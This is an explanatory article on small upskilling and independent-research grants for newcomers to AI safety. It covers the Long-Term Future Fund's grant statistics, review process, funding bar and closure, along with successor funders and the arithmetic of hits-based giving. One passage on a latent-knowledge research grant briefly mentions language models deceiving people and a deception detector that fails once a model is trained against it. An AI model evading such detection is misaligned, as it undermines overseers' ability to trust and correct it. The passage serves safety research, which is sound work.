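# Small Upskilling and Independent-Research Grants for Unproven People in AI Safety

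## What upskilling and independent-research grants are, and who has made them

AI safety research is work on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers never intended. It includes technical work, such as testing whether a model deceives its users, and work on governance, meaning the laws, standards and company rules that might reduce the risks.

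Since 2019, a handful of funders have given people with little or no record in AI safety between a thousand and about a hundred thousand dollars each to study or attempt a research project on their own. The grants are meant to support newcomers such as software engineers and mathematics graduates, who may need months to learn machine learning and the safety literature, and nobody pays a salary for that. Junior jobs are few and competitive. In the early 2020s, newcomers had few ways to try the work, and many of the openings were informal arrangements with established researchers that began with a cold email.

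### The two kinds of grant

An upskilling grant covers living costs, courses or equipment while a person studies to work in AI safety. The aim is for them to learn, and a research result would be a bonus. An independent-research grant is a stipend for a research project outside any employer or university, and the funder hopes for a result, such as a paper, a written-up experiment or a piece of software.

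The best documented funder of both kinds of grant is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which gave out other people's donations and published at least a line about most of its grants. Its upskilling grants varied widely in size. In July 2022 it paid one person $1,000 for three months of upskilling in technical AI safety, to test personal fit and perhaps move into a career in alignment, the part of the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The same month it paid another person $4,524 for six months of self-study. A month earlier it had paid an anonymous recipient $110,000 for a year of upskilling in alignment. The monthly rates were about $330, $750 and $9,200. The third is a professional salary, but the first two would not pay the rent in most large Western cities, so those recipients presumably had savings or other income.

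The way the fund set stipends is part of the explanation. A fund manager, usually part-time, estimated what the applicant could earn for similar work in industry in the place where they planned to live, then compared the request with roughly 70 percent of that figure. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. If they were far apart, the manager might change the amount, and was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. So the tiny grants are probably small because the applicants asked for little.

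The managers chose 70 percent as a compromise between losing good people to better-paid jobs at technology companies and attracting people who saw a grant as easy money with no boss. Recipients had to do without the health insurance, office and administrative help that come with a job. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's longest-serving managers, thought self-employed people should earn 20 to 40 percent more than employees to make up for this. If he was right, a stipend at 70 percent of an industry salary was worth about 50 to 60 percent of it.

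The two kinds of grant overlap in practice. In September 2022 the LTFF paid $60,000 for a year of "independent research and upskilling" to someone leaving academic philosophy for alignment research. The fund's labels do not help much in telling them apart, since it described the $110,000 upskilling grant as a "research stipend". A grant is for upskilling if its main purpose is for the recipient to learn.

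Independent-research grants do not always go to beginners. An unproven applicant has few or no research outputs for a funder to judge, but some of the LTFF's largest stipends went to people with plenty. John Wentworth, already a well-known alignment theorist, received $180,000 for a year in 2022. At the other end, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, describe a $1,500 grant that let Joshua Clymer rent graphics processors for his first technical safety project. Others fell between the two, such as Logan Smith, who received $40,000 from the fund every six months for two years.

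### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

The LTFF began in 2017 as part of EA Funds, through which donors in the effective altruism movement let managers choose grants for them. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The LTFF could fund anything that might improve humanity's long-run prospects, including work on pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, recalled in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that few other funders were making AI safety grants in 2017. Over its last few years, the fund turned mostly to AI.

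The first upskilling grants date from 2019. In its spring round that year, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $875,150 to 21 grantees, according to its *April 2019* (2019). The smallest award, $10,000, went to Orpheus Lummis to upskill in current AI techniques before a doctorate. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decision* (2019) also lists two $30,000 awards to people doing independent research on the foundations of AI safety.

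The fund spent only $1.4 million in 2020 (Long-Term Future Fund, *May 2021*, 2021). Applications then rose from about 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Many upskilling grants date from this period, during which the fund paid 327 grants in sixteen months (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023).

| Period | Grants | Money | Mean grant | Applications accepted |
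|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 round | 21 | $875,150 | $41,700 | not given |
| November 2020 to spring 2021 | 27 | $1.65 million | $61,100 | not given |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | $37,200 | 37.4% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36 million | $38,000 | 19.3% |

(The acceptance rates count applications that the managers turned down without a full review.)

The drop after April 2023 had more to do with money than with the applicants. Funding for long-term causes shrank at the end of 2022, and the managers responded by raising the funding bar, the lowest rating at which they would fund an application. By their own ratings, 28 percent of the grants they had made earlier in 2022 would have fallen below the new bar. In mid-2023, unsure of their income, they also put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that had cleared the bar. Zhang and colleagues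 report that the bar peaked around September 2023 and was back at about its early-2023 level by the following spring. The fund went from about 20 grants a month to about 13, but the mean grant barely changed.

The LTFF had made more than 820 grants by the time it closed, worth just under $35 million in total, with a mean of about $42,000. Well over half of them fall in the last two rows of the table.

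### How much of the total went to individuals starting out

The $35 million is a poor measure of spending on the grants described here, because the LTFF also funded many other things. In 2022 it gave $401,537 to the Centre for the Governance of AI for salaries and overheads, $316,000 to MATS, which pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors, and $250,000 to a large conference. It also paid for a novel and for a study of whether creatine improves cognition.

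An exact split is hard to get because EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which holds 1,591 grants made by all its funds between 2017 and 2025, has filters for fund, date, recipient and size but not purpose. The practical way to get a figure is to read each grant's description. The LTFF published about 260 of them for January 2022 to April 2023. About 50 are for study, courses or career exploration aimed at AI safety, totaling roughly $1.1 million, or an average of $22,000 each. Another 75 or so are stipends for AI safety research by individuals or very small teams outside an institution, worth about $3.3 million. Together, these two groups make up nearly half of the published grants but only a little over a third of the money the fund paid out in the period.

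These numbers are rough because many grant descriptions are a single line, and another reader might classify a dozen or two grants differently. Another 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund to publish nothing, so outsiders can't tell what they were doing. Over $600,000 of the research group's $3.3 million went to three established people, Wentworth, Alexander Turner and Vanessa Kosoy, so the share that went to unproven applicants is smaller than it first looks.

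If the same proportions held over the fund's whole life, the LTFF would have made roughly 150 upskilling grants for about $3 million, and perhaps 240 independent-research grants for $9 or $10 million. This extrapolation is shaky, because the sixteen months were the fund's busiest and nobody has published a comparable breakdown for the rest. The upskilling grants, which attract much of the argument, probably made up less than a tenth of the fund's spending.

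### The closure, and who makes these grants now

In 2026 the LTFF's managers announced that they were stepping back, mainly because they saw better uses for their time and were tired of the legal friction that comes with unusual grants. They chose to close the fund instead of handing over its name. According to Parikh, about $2.8 million of the remaining balance is to go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* states that the fund no longer takes applications or donations.

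The successor is the Transformative AI Fund, also part of EA Funds but with a new full-time team. It starts with about $1 million, expects most of its grants to be below $150,000, and accepts applications from individuals at any time. Its emphasis differs from the LTFF's because the new team argues that the field already has plenty of ways to find and develop people, including upskilling grants, but lacks organisations to employ them. Someone who wants funding for six months of study can still apply, but the team says it is more enthusiastic about people who are founding something. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, treats the fund as a new body and declines to extend its evaluation of the LTFF to it. Donors therefore don't yet have an evaluation of the new fund from Giving What We Can.

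Some of the former managers still make grants part-time through other channels, including the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons. Habryka started Lightcone Commons, where several large donors use a shared set of evaluators to divide up their money. Its organisers expect to give out $15 million to $25 million in the first round, and they have imported almost every LTFF application whose applicant agreed to it. Individuals are eligible, but it is not yet known how many will win money in competition with organisations.

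Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, is the biggest funder by a wide margin. Its AI teams told candidates in a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, close to what the LTFF gave away in nine years. Most of this money goes to larger projects, but Coefficient Giving also has a programme for individuals, described in *Career Development and Transition Funding*. It is open to people at any career stage who want to build skills or move into roles that reduce global catastrophic risks. Applications are open until further notice, and Coefficient Giving aims to answer within six weeks.

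In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began assessing those applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, an organisation known for its introductory courses on AI safety, which also makes its own career-transition grants. Coefficient Giving said the arrangement would last several weeks and kept the final decision. It had also overlapped with the LTFF. As Open Philanthropy, it supplied about 45 percent of the LTFF's money in 2022, before the LTFF distanced itself in 2023. So for much of the period, an applicant rejected by both Coefficient Giving and the LTFF had been turned down by separate judges whose funding came partly from the same source.

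Manifund instead gives budgets to regranters, individuals who make grants on their own judgement, and publishes each grant with the regranter's name and often their reasons. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* puts the total at $5.1 million across 331 grants, an average of about $15,000. Small grants do not necessarily go to beginners. In the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, regranters made 146 grants worth $2.0 million, and the largest recipient was Forethought, a research organisation that received $365,000 from five regranters. Only two of the 146 titles mention a career transition or career support, and both grants, about $70,000 in total, came from one regranter, Joel Becker. Others paid for independent work without calling it that, including two grants of $10,000 for three months' full-time programming on Inspect, a tool for testing AI models. Even so, someone with no track record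 and no contacts among the regranters has had less opportunity to get a grant from Manifund than from the LTFF.

Applicants in 2026 therefore have more funders to approach than they did in 2017, but the one fund that regularly paid unknown individuals is gone. Its record is the best evidence available to the remaining funders, who would want to learn three things from it: how managers chose among people who had little to be judged by, whether the fund could tell from what someone did with a first $10,000 whether to offer more, and what became of the recipients and whether they would have done as well without the grant. The last is the hardest to find out.

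## How funders choose among people with no track record

The LTFF's managers put unproven applicants through the same fairly light process as everyone else. By 2023, one person usually did most of the judging on each application.

### From form to payment

In 2019 and 2020 the fund ran three application rounds a year, with roughly 50 applications in each. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced the rounds with rolling applications. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), she guesses that this greatly increased the fund's impact, because other funders either had deadlines or considered a narrower range of projects.

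Applicants sent in a plan and a budget. The eligibility criteria, which Caleb Parikh wrote at the request of the fund's lawyers, required evidence of the skills needed for the proposed work or study. Credentials, past experience or "a particularly remarkable application" would do, so in principle a person could qualify on the application alone. Anyone asking for career support also had to show a strong interest in a priority area such as AI risk, for which an application that showed familiarity with the field could be enough.

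The fund then rejected applications that had little to do with its aims, such as requests from animal shelters, without a full review. Bergal and colleagues report that between January 2022 and April 2023 it accepted 37.4 percent of all applications and 50.0 percent of those it reviewed in full, which implies that it rejected about a quarter without a full review. The median response time was 29 days.

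A one-in-two chance probably overstates a newcomer's odds, because both rates mix beginners with established researchers and organisations. The rates are also hard to reconcile with Bergal's count for March 2022 to March 2023, when the fund received 878 applications and funded 263, or 30 percent. The higher figures may leave out applications that people withdrew or that managers had yet to decide.

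The chair assigned each remaining application to one fund manager, the "principal investigator", who assessed its benefits, drawbacks and cost. Managers typically worked 3 to 10 hours a week for the fund, and they varied in how far they looked beyond the application form. Zhang and colleagues describe a $17,000 grant on the security of new biotechnology, for which Linch Zhang asked an academic in the field for frank feedback and then checked the academic's reasoning with a researcher outside academia. In AI safety, managers often relied on references. Some also talked with the applicant, as Oliver Habryka did before a $22,000 grant for local meetups.

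In a 2023 post for the Long-Term Future Fund, Zhang and Parikh explain that the investigator scored each application from -5 to +5, other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average was above the funding bar. By then, applications had grown so much faster than the team that only one manager reviewed most of them, with the chair as a second reader, so there were often few scores to average. Bergal thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

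When several managers looked at an application and disagreed, they voted. Zhang and colleagues describe one such case, a $99,330 grant to a group that builds websites for people new to AI safety. It passed with the investigator's strong support, although two other managers who studied it in detail did not think it met the bar. The fund's rule of thumb was to lean towards funding when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because the managers thought one person's excitement was a better guide to an exceptional grant than everyone's mild approval.

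Averaging the managers' scores can let one enthusiastic manager get an application funded. Scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3.0, which clears a bar of 2.9, although two of the three managers would have turned the application down. An application that all three score at 2.8 fails. Averaging helps people without a record, who are unlikely to impress a whole committee but might win over one member. It also lets one strong objection sink an application that two managers like.

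After approval, the chair and the director of EA Funds reviewed the size of the grant. The LTFF's remaining steps were presumably much like those of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a sister fund with some of the same managers. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, other reviewers check matters outside the managers' expertise, chiefly charity law, and almost all approved applications pass. Administrators then complete the paperwork with the recipient.

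Half of applicants heard back within a month, but some waited far longer. In mid-2023, Bergal put the mean response time across the fund's history at 54 days. Rejected applicants often never learned why, because the managers gave feedback only when one of them was keen to give it.

### How high the bar was for a beginner

The bar was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 after that. Managers did not score very precisely except near the bar, since they only needed to know whether an application was likely to clear it.

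Zhang described the kind of early-career application that was borderline for the fund. The applicant is finishing or has just finished a degree at a leading university and wants 6 to 12 months to pursue a research project, take a course in AI safety, or read enough to decide which risks matter most. The applicant shows some signs of interest, such as attending a reading group, and of above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. The managers don't find the proposal compelling, even if the applicant's mentor does. Zhang thought the median application of this kind was a bit below the 2.5 bar and just above the 2.0 bar.

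The same graduate with the same plan would probably have got a grant in the summer of 2022 and been rejected a year later. An applicant who took a 2023 rejection as a verdict on their ability would have been reading too much into it.

In such a borderline case, more signs of dedication, a more substantial record in a relevant area or an indication of exceptional talent would have raised Zhang's opinion. Evidence of deceit or of reckless action without consulting others would have lowered it, as would rumours of untrustworthy behaviour that were not serious enough to investigate.

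Asking for less money seems to have helped too. Zhang and Parikh ranked six months of real applications by score and blended them into fictional examples, grouped by how much money the fund would need before it reached them. With only $1 million to spend in six months, the fund would pay for a $7,500 stipend to help a physics doctoral student move into AI safety over four months. It would need $5 million before it reached a $75,000 stipend for a gifted recent master's graduate working with a senior researcher. A handful of composites can only suggest a pattern, but the fund's way of comparing grants would produce one like it.

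The later cases in the Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* suggest that competition at the margin increased. These cases, again fictionalised, are applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected. In six of the nine, the applicants already have research publications, several of them in major machine-learning venues. None of the nine is simply a request for time to study. If these cases are representative, applicants with a modest research record were by then competing for the last available dollars, and someone with no record would have needed an unusually strong application or an unusually small budget.

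### How managers weighed a case

The managers rarely tried to calculate what a grant was worth. One guessed in 2023 that they made explicit back-of-the-envelope estimates for 5 to 20 percent of applications. Another had made such estimates for whole classes of grant, such as stipends for independent researchers, and then used rough rules for individual cases.

A different manager usually compared each application with a "breakeven" grant, one that is only just worth making. Suppose the breakeven grant costs $20,000 and an applicant asks for $50,000. The manager asks whether two grants like the applicant's would do more good than five breakeven grants, since either set would cost $100,000. If they would, the application deserves funding.

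With this method, a manager doesn't have to estimate, for example, the chance that a year of study reduces the risk from AI. It also accounts for the size of the request, since an applicant who asks for $100,000 has to look like a better use of money than five applicants asking for $20,000 each. But the comparison depends on how accurately the manager judges both the breakeven grant and the applicant, and the manager knows less about a newcomer than about the breakeven grant.

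Managers also disagreed about how much talent should count. At least one opposed funding people for talent alone, because weak work lowers the quality of a small field and attracts more weak work. On that view, funding a talented person's poor project could do some harm as well as waste the money.

### Two decisions by Thomas Larsen

Two of the fifteen longer grant explanations in the April 2023 report, both by guest manager Thomas Larsen, concern AI safety researchers who were just starting out. Neither grant was for upskilling, but the explanations show how a manager reasoned about people with little track record.

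Joseph Bloom received $50,000 for six months of research on decision transformers, neural networks that learn to choose actions in much the same way as a language model learns to predict the next word. He wanted to find the "circuits" inside them, the parts of the network that carry out a particular step of the computation. He had already found some in a decision transformer trained on a simple task. Larsen thought the write-up of that work was solid and that he had learned something from it about what this kind of training produces. He also considered the topic neglected and very relevant to safety.

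Besides the work itself, Larsen had a reference who placed Bloom among the top three participants in ARENA, a training course in the engineering skills that alignment research needs. The reference also described Bloom as very motivated and inclined to act on his own initiative.

Larsen then considered what Bloom would do without the money. He might find another funder or get a job as a research engineer at a safety organisation such as Redwood Research or Conjecture. Larsen encouraged Bloom to apply for those jobs because he thought people are generally more productive in an organisation than alone. But the jobs were so competitive that Bloom would probably not get one, and in that case Larsen thought it would be great to pay him to work independently. Larsen didn't treat the likely rejections as evidence against Bloom. This is reasonable when employers turn down many capable people, but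 it also means the fund learned little from the employers' decisions.

The other grant gave Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos $167,480 for six months, or about $7,000 per person per month. The four had begun the project at MATS, the mentoring programme, and wanted to continue it.

The team was building on *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a paper by Colin Burns and colleagues about finding out what a language model treats as true, regardless of its output. The method looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracks whether a statement is true, using the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. The team proposed considering two statements at once, which gives more rules to work with. For example, the probability of p must equal the probability of "p and q" plus the probability of "p and not q". They also wanted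 to connect the method to research on how networks work internally.

Larsen asked whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely this team was to succeed. He was lukewarm on the first question. He thought the research might make it slightly easier to notice that a model was deceiving people, but he expected the detector to fail once developers trained a model against it. Still, he thought better detection could strengthen the case for halting development before the systems became too dangerous.

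He was not much more enthusiastic about the plan. The application was not very specific, and the ideas in the team's online write-up seemed to him reasonable to try but not amazing. He expected most of the benefit to come from the team studying the results and thinking of something better. The team had done reasonable work at MATS, including starting a replication of the original paper. None of the four had an established research record, although they had published several papers.

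Larsen had strong references from Burns and John Wentworth, and he wrote that they made him a lot more excited about the project. They had to count for a good deal, because he doubted both its direction and its specific ideas. Burns was well placed to judge whether the four understood his method, but he may also have been pleased to see others take it up, which is a reason to discount his enthusiasm a little.

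### What stood in for a record

Both applications included a small piece of finished work. Bloom had a result that Larsen could read and judge for himself, and the Latent Knowledge team had a partial replication. Work like this is probably the most useful thing a newcomer can offer, because its value doesn't depend on knowing anyone, but the manager has to understand the subject to judge it.

The fund also relied on selection by other programs. MATS had many more qualified applicants than places, so its participants had already beaten strong competition, and a mentor had watched them work for weeks. The April 2023 report lists at least seven grants, totaling about $460,000, to people extending or following up work from MATS. Bloom's ranking in ARENA served a similar purpose and was more informative than a certificate because it compared him with his classmates.

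References confirmed that a person was competent, and they could also outweigh a manager's doubts about the research idea. Habryka had repeatedly funded Alexander Turner despite doubting his research directions, because Turner had already shown that he did good work. The Latent Knowledge team had no comparable record, but its two references allowed Larsen to set aside similar doubts. An applicant with neither a record nor references has to persuade the manager that the idea is good, which is hardest for beginners.

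Funders could accept less evidence about an applicant when the grant was very small. The fund's managers justified Joshua Clymer's $1,500 project largely by describing it as cheap and tractable, though he had earlier worked on communications in the field. The sister fund's managers write that they are very open to applicants without experience in AI safety who show "other signals" that they may do great work. For the smallest grants, a sensible plan and some background in a neighbouring field may have been enough.

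Most of these signals favour people who already know someone. A reference carries weight when the manager knows the referee, and rumours only reach people in the same circles. One manager wrote in 2023 that almost all the fund's grantees were already enmeshed in the communities around effective altruism and existential risk. A former manager, commenting on Bergal's reflections, had grown sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision, and thought full-time managers and more structure would help. The LTFF was good at funding people who had done little research, but it is much less clear how well it served those who were also unknown in these circles.

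### The legal case for paying someone to learn

None of the fifteen longer explanations in the April 2023 report covers an upskilling grant, so the report mostly omits the managers' reasoning about the fifty or so grants of that kind. It does include a special two-sentence note on upskilling grants, which the fund's lawyers asked for.

The note begins with one of the fund's charitable purposes, which is to encourage "qualified and thoughtful individuals" to think about global catastrophic risks and find solutions to them. According to the note, the fund does this by paying such people to research issues like AI alignment, so that they become more knowledgeable, change careers, or both. The lawyers presumably wanted this in writing because a charity that pays a private individual's living costs must be able to explain how the public benefits.

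In the note, the public benefit is a better-informed person who may go on to work on the problem, with no mention of a paper or any other output. A recipient who studies for six months and then decides against the field is still better informed, which meets at least part of the stated purpose.

This makes an upskilling application harder to judge than Bloom's. Larsen could ask whether a project would help if it succeeded, but a request for three months with a textbook has no project to examine, so nearly everything depends on what the manager thinks of the person. The note's only tests are "qualified" and "thoughtful", and it defines neither. The eligibility criteria are a little more concrete, requiring relevant skills and a demonstrated interest, but someone who already had plenty of both would need the grant less.

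### One person with a budget

People seeking money through Manifund post their projects publicly, and no committee decides which to fund. By mid-2026, 22 regranters had backed 201 projects this way. An applicant needs only one regranter to say yes, which should suit someone whose promise only a specialist would recognize.

There are few people to ask. According to Manifund, fourteen regranters made grants in the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, and two of them gave only $100 each. Their published reasons show that they often rely on people they know. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had invited Forethought to apply. Joel Becker wrote that colleagues heavily influenced his view of the head of a new research group in Sydney. Larsen, another regranter, asked several people he trusted about a project before funding it.

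Nanda gave another reason for funding a blogging fellowship. He believed other funders had overlooked it, so he did not have to worry about adverse selection, the risk that a project is still looking for money because better-informed funders have turned it down. The worry is greater with a stranger, because the regranter can't easily find out whether the person has been unlucky or whether others know of a problem.

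Regranting may be more useful to unknown people when the grants are very small. Ryan Kidd made roughly a quarter of the cycle's 146 grants, many of them for a few thousand dollars or less. These include $900 for a student to present interpretability research at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about $500 for a researcher to travel from China to a conference on AI control. Such grants risk little money and let recipients meet people who could later act as references.

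### A staffed programme

Coefficient Giving employs grantmakers and publishes more about what it wants. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, it listed 21 areas of technical safety research and said it expected to prioritize proposals within them. This let outsiders learn what the funder was interested in without knowing anyone there. But the list leaned towards areas the evaluators already knew, which put newcomers with unusual ideas at a disadvantage before anyone had read their proposals.

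Beginners would more naturally use Coefficient Giving's separate programme for career development. The separation probably matters a great deal, because professional grantmakers would otherwise tend to spend their time on larger grants. Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to move $30 million in a year, which would take 1,500 grants of $20,000, or about six every working day.

*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a post of advice to a new grantmaker, supports the same conclusion with arithmetic. Finding a new $1 million opportunity that is ten times as good as the funding bar creates $9 million of value, measured in dollars spent at the bar. Correctly funding a $1 million project that is 1.5 times as good as the bar creates $0.5 million. The post therefore advises looking for outstanding projects and spending less effort on close calls. By the same calculation, a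 $20,000 stipend creates only $180,000 of value even if the recipient is ten times as good as the bar, which is less than the $0.5 million gained by getting one borderline million-dollar decision right.

The post's author cautions that many of the points come from reasoning rather than experience, and the calculation changes if a stipend launches a career worth hundreds of times its cost. But a grantmaker who follows the advice has little reason to spend an afternoon on an unknown graduate. The author also writes that most great ideas come from a grantmaker's network, which further disadvantages people outside it.

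The Transformative AI Fund is closer to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in how people reach it. In his closing announcement for the LTFF, Parikh wrote that he expected the new fund to remain a well-known place where individuals could apply without an introduction.

### The S-process

Lightcone Commons uses the S-process, which separates the people who judge projects from the people who pay for them. The method was devised for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn and others. Funders have since used it to give away more than $100 million.

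The organisers recruit evaluators, who examine applications, look for other projects worth funding, and rank them all. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's version, the evaluators then meet to discuss their assessments, voting on which topics to discuss first, and can revise their views until the last meeting ends. Each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and software combines the rankings using these weights. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if one funder giving away $9 million and another giving away $1 million both want to support a $50,000 stipend, the first would pay $45,000 and the second $5,000.

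In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka explains that funders keep full control of their money and that nobody can veto a recommendation. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the first round, adds in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that funders can bring their own evaluators or choose projects directly.

For an unknown applicant, the S-process has some of the appeal of regranting. If a funder with $1 million gives one evaluator a fifth of the weight, that evaluator in effect directs about $200,000, enough to pay for several small stipends even if the other evaluators are indifferent. Applications don't have to clear an average score, so a sceptical evaluator can't drag down one that another evaluator loves.

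The hard part is getting an evaluator to look closely. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes an earlier round by the same organisation that used about five evaluators. The organisers chose them partly because their networks included applicants and referees. This makes checking quicker and more reliable for people within those networks but doesn't help people outside them.

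Evaluators' pay may also discourage small grants. Evaluators at Lightcone Commons receive 2 percent of the money they recommend. If each evaluator's share depends on their own recommendations, they would earn $400 for recommending a $20,000 stipend and $10,000 for recommending a $500,000 grant to an organisation, although checking a stranger's ability can easily take as long as checking an organisation's accounts. Evaluators with a strong interest in finding new people may assess them anyway, and the applications imported from the LTFF give them a pool of individuals to look through.

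## The case for making many small bets

Some funders doubt that anyone can reliably pick the best newcomers, so they fund many and expect most of the grants to achieve little. They think a few recipients will do enough good to justify funding them all, and that a small grant at the right moment can determine whether such a person tries the work at all.

### Hits-based giving

The general argument was first made about much larger sums. In a 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy described what it called hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts many failures because a few enormous successes may account for most of the good it does. Open Philanthropy was even open to funding work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail.

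The essay compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value, or average result over many such grants, of 500 deaths prevented, so a funder who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer the safe grant.

The example shows only that risk is no reason to refuse a grant. Open Philanthropy also expected the best grants to be risky, partly because of past successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill when few others would. It also reasoned that philanthropists can back ideas that governments and companies avoid, because they don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience.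 If a project already has strong evidence behind it and a high chance of success, someone else has probably funded it.

The essay also recommended having very few people make each decision, because a compromise among many tends to be defensible but rarely extraordinary. The same reasoning supports the LTFF managers' habit of leaning towards an application that one of them loves.

### Applying it to beginners

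When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in 2026, it told donors to expect "power-law" payoffs, in which most grants return little or nothing and a few great successes produce most of the total value, enough to make up for the rest. It added that donors who disagreed might have a good reason to give elsewhere.

EA Funds also explained that small sums matter because a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs, and many large funders don't make grants that small. The number of people who try to start something also depends partly on the cost of trying. Someone who can't get money in time may take a safer option, such as a doctorate or a secure job. EA Funds was mainly thinking of people who found organisations, but the cost of trying also matters to a software engineer deciding whether to stop working for six months to study.

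The LTFF's managers reasoned similarly about their first upskilling grants. The manager who recommended $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis in 2019 was less confident in it than in any other grant they recommended that round. They had heard generally positive reviews but hadn't had time to look into them. Still, they thought time for self-study could be exceptionally valuable to people entering alignment, particularly those on an academic path that might otherwise draw them into making AI systems more capable. The grant was small and seemed unlikely to do much harm, so they were comfortable with less checking. A manager recommending an independent-research grant in that round also had reservations, but saw a significant chance that the recipient would become an excellent researcher and very little chance of serious damage.

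In both cases the managers tolerated doubt about the person because the possible loss was small. The original argument for hits-based giving is mostly about doubtful ideas. According to the current version of Coefficient Giving's essay *Hits-Based Giving*, the funder looks for people with strong track records, even when their approach is unproven, because it has consistently found that past performance predicts future results. The essay's leading example is David Baker, who was already a leader in his field when the funder began supporting his protein-design laboratory in 2017, and who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Extending the argument to unproven people therefore also requires assuming that some newcomers are far better than they look on paper and that a small grant is a cheap way to reach them.

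### What the successes have to be worth

Making many small grants is worthwhile only if the successes are valuable enough to cover the cost of the failures. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $30,000, for a total of $3 million. If 5 recipients succeed and the other 95 achieve nothing, each success has to be worth $600,000 on average for the funder to break even. If only 2 succeed, each has to be worth $1.5 million on average. The break-even value is the cost of one grant divided by the share of grants that succeed.

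"Worth $600,000" here means doing as much good as the funder's next-best use of $600,000. If a success is someone who becomes a good safety researcher, and each year of their work is worth $100,000 more than it costs to employ them, they would take six years to reach $600,000 and fifteen to reach $1.5 million. A funder who expects the most important decisions about AI to come within a few years couldn't count on fifteen years of such work.

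The required value rises if some successful recipients would have done just as well without the money. The right-hand column of this table assumes that half would have.

| Share of $30,000 grants that succeed | Break-even value of each success | Break-even value if half would have succeeded anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3 million | $6 million |
| 2% | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| 5% | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
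| 10% | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| 20% | $150,000 | $300,000 |

Grants that don't lead to a major success may also do some good. If each of the 100 grants produces $10,000 of value by leaving the recipient better informed, together they recover $1 million of the $3 million spent. Five successes would then need to be worth only $400,000 each to cover the rest. A funder should also count the cost of its staff's time and any harm that weak projects do, both of which raise that figure.

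To judge its grants, a funder needs to know the success rate, the average value of a success, the share of successes that depended on the grant, and what good or harm the other grants did. The success rate is the easiest of these to observe, but it doesn't show whether the grants were worth the money. If a funder spends $3 million on 100 grants and 2 percent succeed, with each success worth $5 million, it gets $10 million of value. If 20 percent succeed but each success is worth $100,000, it gets $2 million, which is less than it spent. A funder defending a 2 percent success rate therefore has to show that its successes were large, not just that successes are rare.

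Luck makes even the success rate hard to measure. If every grant has a 2 percent chance of success, a portfolio of 100 will contain no successes about 13 percent of the time and five or more about 5 percent of the time. If the true chance is 5 percent, the portfolio will contain two or fewer successes about 12 percent of the time. A hundred grants are therefore often too few to tell a 2 percent success rate, at which each success needs to be worth $1.5 million, from a 5 percent rate, at which each needs to be worth $600,000.

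The LTFF spent roughly $3 million on upskilling grants for perhaps 150 people, or about $20,000 each. At that size, the grants break even if each success is worth $400,000 at a 5 percent success rate, or $1 million at 2 percent. Smaller stipends lower the break-even value, provided they are still big enough to let the person try.

The same arithmetic limits how far a funder should go down its list of applicants. Suppose it ranks and funds 100 people, and all five successes come from the top 50. The bottom 50 then cost $1.5 million and return nothing, even if the portfolio breaks even. An argument for making more grants therefore has to show that the next person on the list is worth funding.

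The case for many small bets therefore depends heavily on how well funders can predict success. If managers could identify the five future successes in advance, they would fund only those five, for $150,000. If they could not tell applicants apart at all, their grantees would succeed at the same rate as applicants in general. Making many small bets is most attractive between these extremes, when managers can rule out the weak applicants but can't tell which of the plausible ones will be exceptional.

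### Finding people nobody thought to ask

In much early funding, the funder decides what should exist and then looks for someone to build it. EA Funds argues that this works well for ideas people already know about, but that open applications find projects "nobody thought to ask for". It expects a meaningful share of the Transformative AI Fund's best grants to be ones its staff would not have known to solicit. It also warns that donors who search on their own tend to fund whatever is easiest to find, which is often what least needs their money.

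The argument for making many small bets is stronger for unproven people than for organisations. A grantmaker can find a small organisation through its website or its other funders, but a physics graduate who has read about alignment in the evenings has neither, and can only reach a funder by writing to one.

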